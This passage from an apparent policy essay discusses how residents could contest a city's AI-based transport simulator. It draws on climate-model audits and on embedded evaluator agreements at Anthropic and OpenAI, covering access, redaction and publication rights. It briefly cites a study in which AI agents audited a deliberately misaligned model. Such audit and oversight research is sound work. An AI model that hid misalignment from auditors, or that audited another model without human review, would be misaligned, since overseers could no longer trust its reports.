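A right to rerun the city's simulator would let residents submit other settings and require the city to publish the results. Epoch AI's public sandbox for GATE is a precedent. The city's simulator would cost more to open to the public, because each run makes thousands of calls to a commercial language model. A quota for each group and a deadline for the city's reply would limit the cost.

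People could make many challenges without running the model again. If the city publishes separate results for richer and poorer residents, anyone can calculate that the buses win when w is 1.5. But disabled drivers who object that the simulation left them out would need a new run with different simulated people.

Research on contestable AI, meaning systems that people can dispute and get changed, suggests some of the obstacles. For *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), Kars Alfrink and colleagues made a film about an imagined city vehicle that uses AI in ways residents could challenge, and showed it to 17 civil servants who work with AI in a large European city. The officials raised concerns about who would take part, how challenges would fit into existing democratic procedures, and whether cities had enough skilled staff. Their concerns were informed expectations, since nobody had yet used the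 design.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) provides better evidence that public input can change a model. Saffron Huang and colleagues had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a language model, then trained a model on those principles. This model showed less social bias than one trained on the developer's own principles and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. However, the participants set general rules once and could not contest a particular answer. The city could use a similar process to choose w, because that choice is a question about fairness that residents are entitled to answer. Planners can estimate the elasticity of car trips from traffic counts, so this process would be a poor way to choose it.

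The right to rerun a simulator does little for people who lack the time or expertise to use it. If the simulator costs $500,000, setting aside 5% would give critics $25,000, perhaps enough for a short audit with AI tools but far too little for one like Keepin's, which took two years. The council should not choose the critics, since it may already prefer one of the policies. Opposition councillors or a university could choose them instead.

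### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have recently begun to let outside evaluators into their offices. These evaluators study the safety of AI systems, not policy simulators, but their agreements with the companies show what access and publication rights an outsider can get from a private developer.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish their findings without a company veto. But Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

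A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would work inside OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its pilot in unusual detail, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
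|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models and tests, with OpenAI deciding on further requests | Limited by agreed rules |
| Right to publish | No company veto | Editorial control, but nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Public reports that can explain the limits on the work |
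| Redaction | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request it for non-public information | – |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI declined. It can take disputes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw internal data on training and unreleased models and interviewed staff. This deep access enabled METR to estimate, with wide uncertainty, that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other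 AI developers. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions and did so.

The access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's private and public reports that outsiders could not have found from the public one alone. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty, giving a central estimate just below two and describing a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

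METR also published its disagreements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Reviewers can therefore publish dissent under such agreements, and a company may act on it.

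Readers still have to trust METR, because they can't examine the redacted evidence. IIASA's modellers could find Keepin's mistake in his published calculation, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR could find one in the redacted part of the assessment.

The OpenAI agreements have drawn more criticism. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what the company promised. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken of "employee level" access, which Transluce says it does not have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to hold it, but agrees that it does not meet the pledge. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that by 4 December Apollo Research was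 saying that OpenAI had narrowed the project and that this might prevent a definite finding. The public knows about this problem because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain its limits.

The city should ask for that right in its contract with the simulator's supplier. It should also refuse any ban on publishing findings about internal models if one of them produced the results the council saw. Someone other than the supplier should decide disputes over redactions.

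### Corrections that reach every user

Suppose a critic discovers that the simulator counted part of the bus passengers' time savings twice, and correcting the error lowers the total benefit of cheaper buses from $16 million to $11 million. By then a bus company has used the old figure to plan its fleet, and a consultant has copied it into a report for a neighbouring town.

The city could keep a register of organisations that use its results and notify them of errors. Each notice should state the error, the figures it affects, the corrected values and any remaining disagreement. When NGFS first told users about problems with its damage function, it left out the critics' much lower estimate. People who copied a figure from a newspaper would not be on the register, so each published figure should also carry a version number and a link to a page showing its current status.

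Developers may also train new language models on the old report, and a notice cannot remove the wrong figure from a model that has already learned it. Before using the next version of the simulator, the city can check for this by asking it about the earlier study.

### Where the comparison with climate models breaks down

IAMs change slowly enough for critics to catch up. METR's review of Anthropic's August report was quick by AI standards, but it appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after the July date of the models it covered. A city that waits for a full audit of each version may always be using an unaudited one. It could instead repeat a short set of tests, such as the diagnostic shocks, after every update and save the full audit for major changes.

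IAMs and language models also differ in who owns them. Universities and public institutes built many of the best-known IAMs, and several teams have published their code. A language model's developer has commercial reasons to keep information private, as Anthropic's redactions show. Ou and colleagues expect that access, equity and control could matter as much as the technical problems, even for the climate model they propose, and they call for open governance with participants from many regions.

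AI-built models have a large advantage in speed. Testing every combination of 20 two-valued inputs would take ten years with a model that needs five minutes a run, but 12 days with an emulator that needs one second. Ou and colleagues hope that reducing the computing needed will let researchers explore uncertainty much better than they can now. Analysts would still need to confirm the emulator's most surprising results with the original model.

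AI can also reduce the work of auditing. For the Transparency Index, AI agents helped find information about six companies that had not prepared their own reports, though people still had to review all of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model better when they had access to the researchers' verbal descriptions of internal activity. But an AI auditor may make the same mistakes as the model it checks, so the city should not let one language model audit another without human review.

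Quick runs also make it easier to search for a convenient answer. Suppose the wording of the prompt affects the result at random, so that each version has a 10% chance of favouring the buses. Someone who tries 20 versions has an 88% chance of finding at least one that does (1 − 0.9^20). This search might take an afternoon with the simulator, but it would take much longer with an IAM that needs hours for each run. The city therefore has even more reason than climate modellers to fix the protocol in advance and publish every run.

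### How much procedure is worth the delay?

Supporters of faster adoption can fairly complain about a double standard. Cities often choose transport policies using a consultant's spreadsheet, and few people demand a protocol, a public rerun and a fund for critics before the council votes. Residents also remain stuck in traffic while the city tests its simulator.

The example shows roughly when this objection is right. If the council counts every dollar equally, the wrong choice costs $4 million a year, or $40 million over ten years. Either policy is worth at least $16 million a year, so each month of delay costs at least $1.3 million. Suppose the simulator, used without checks, has a 40% chance of picking the wrong policy.

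| Procedure | Chance of the wrong choice | Average saving from better choices | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | – | – |
| One month: record, simple formula and shocks | 30% | $4 million | $1.3 million |
| Six months: the full procedure | 25% | $6 million | $8 million |

Here only the short procedure is worthwhile. If the wrong choice cost ten times as much, the full procedure would save $60 million and easily justify the wait. A city seldom knows these probabilities, but it usually knows whether it can reverse a decision. For example, it could cut bus fares for three months and count the passengers, which would provide better evidence than a simulation. It can't test a tunnel this way, so the decision to build one needs more checking beforehand.

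Rules meant to make models easier to challenge could also leave the city with only one model if they require too much documentation. A large supplier can afford to produce hundreds of pages, but a small research group may give up.

### One shared model or several?

A government could commission one simulator for all its cities. Experts could audit it more thoroughly than any city could audit its own, and smaller towns could use it without hiring specialists. The results would also be comparable across cities, and comparability is much of what made the RCPs and SSPs useful.

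Cities that share a model could all make the same mistake. Suppose that 30 cities face the same choice, and any one model has a 20% chance of recommending the wrong policy. If they all use the same model, there is a 20% chance that all 30 will choose wrongly, and no city will have tried the alternative. If each used an independent model of the same quality, an average of six would choose wrongly, and they could compare their results with those of the other cities. Real models would be far less independent than this, especially if their suppliers all rented the same language model.

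Using several models also has drawbacks. Each needs its own audit, and a mayor can quote whichever one supports the policy the mayor already wanted. The protocol can limit such selective quoting by requiring the city to publish the results of every model that took part.

Cities could share the expensive parts of modelling while keeping their models separate. A shared collection of recent fare changes and road charges would let small teams test their models cheaply, and a common format would make the results comparable. The format should be more flexible than the IPCC's template for scenarios, so that a team with a conventional traffic model that doesn't cover residents' opinions can leave those fields blank and still take part.
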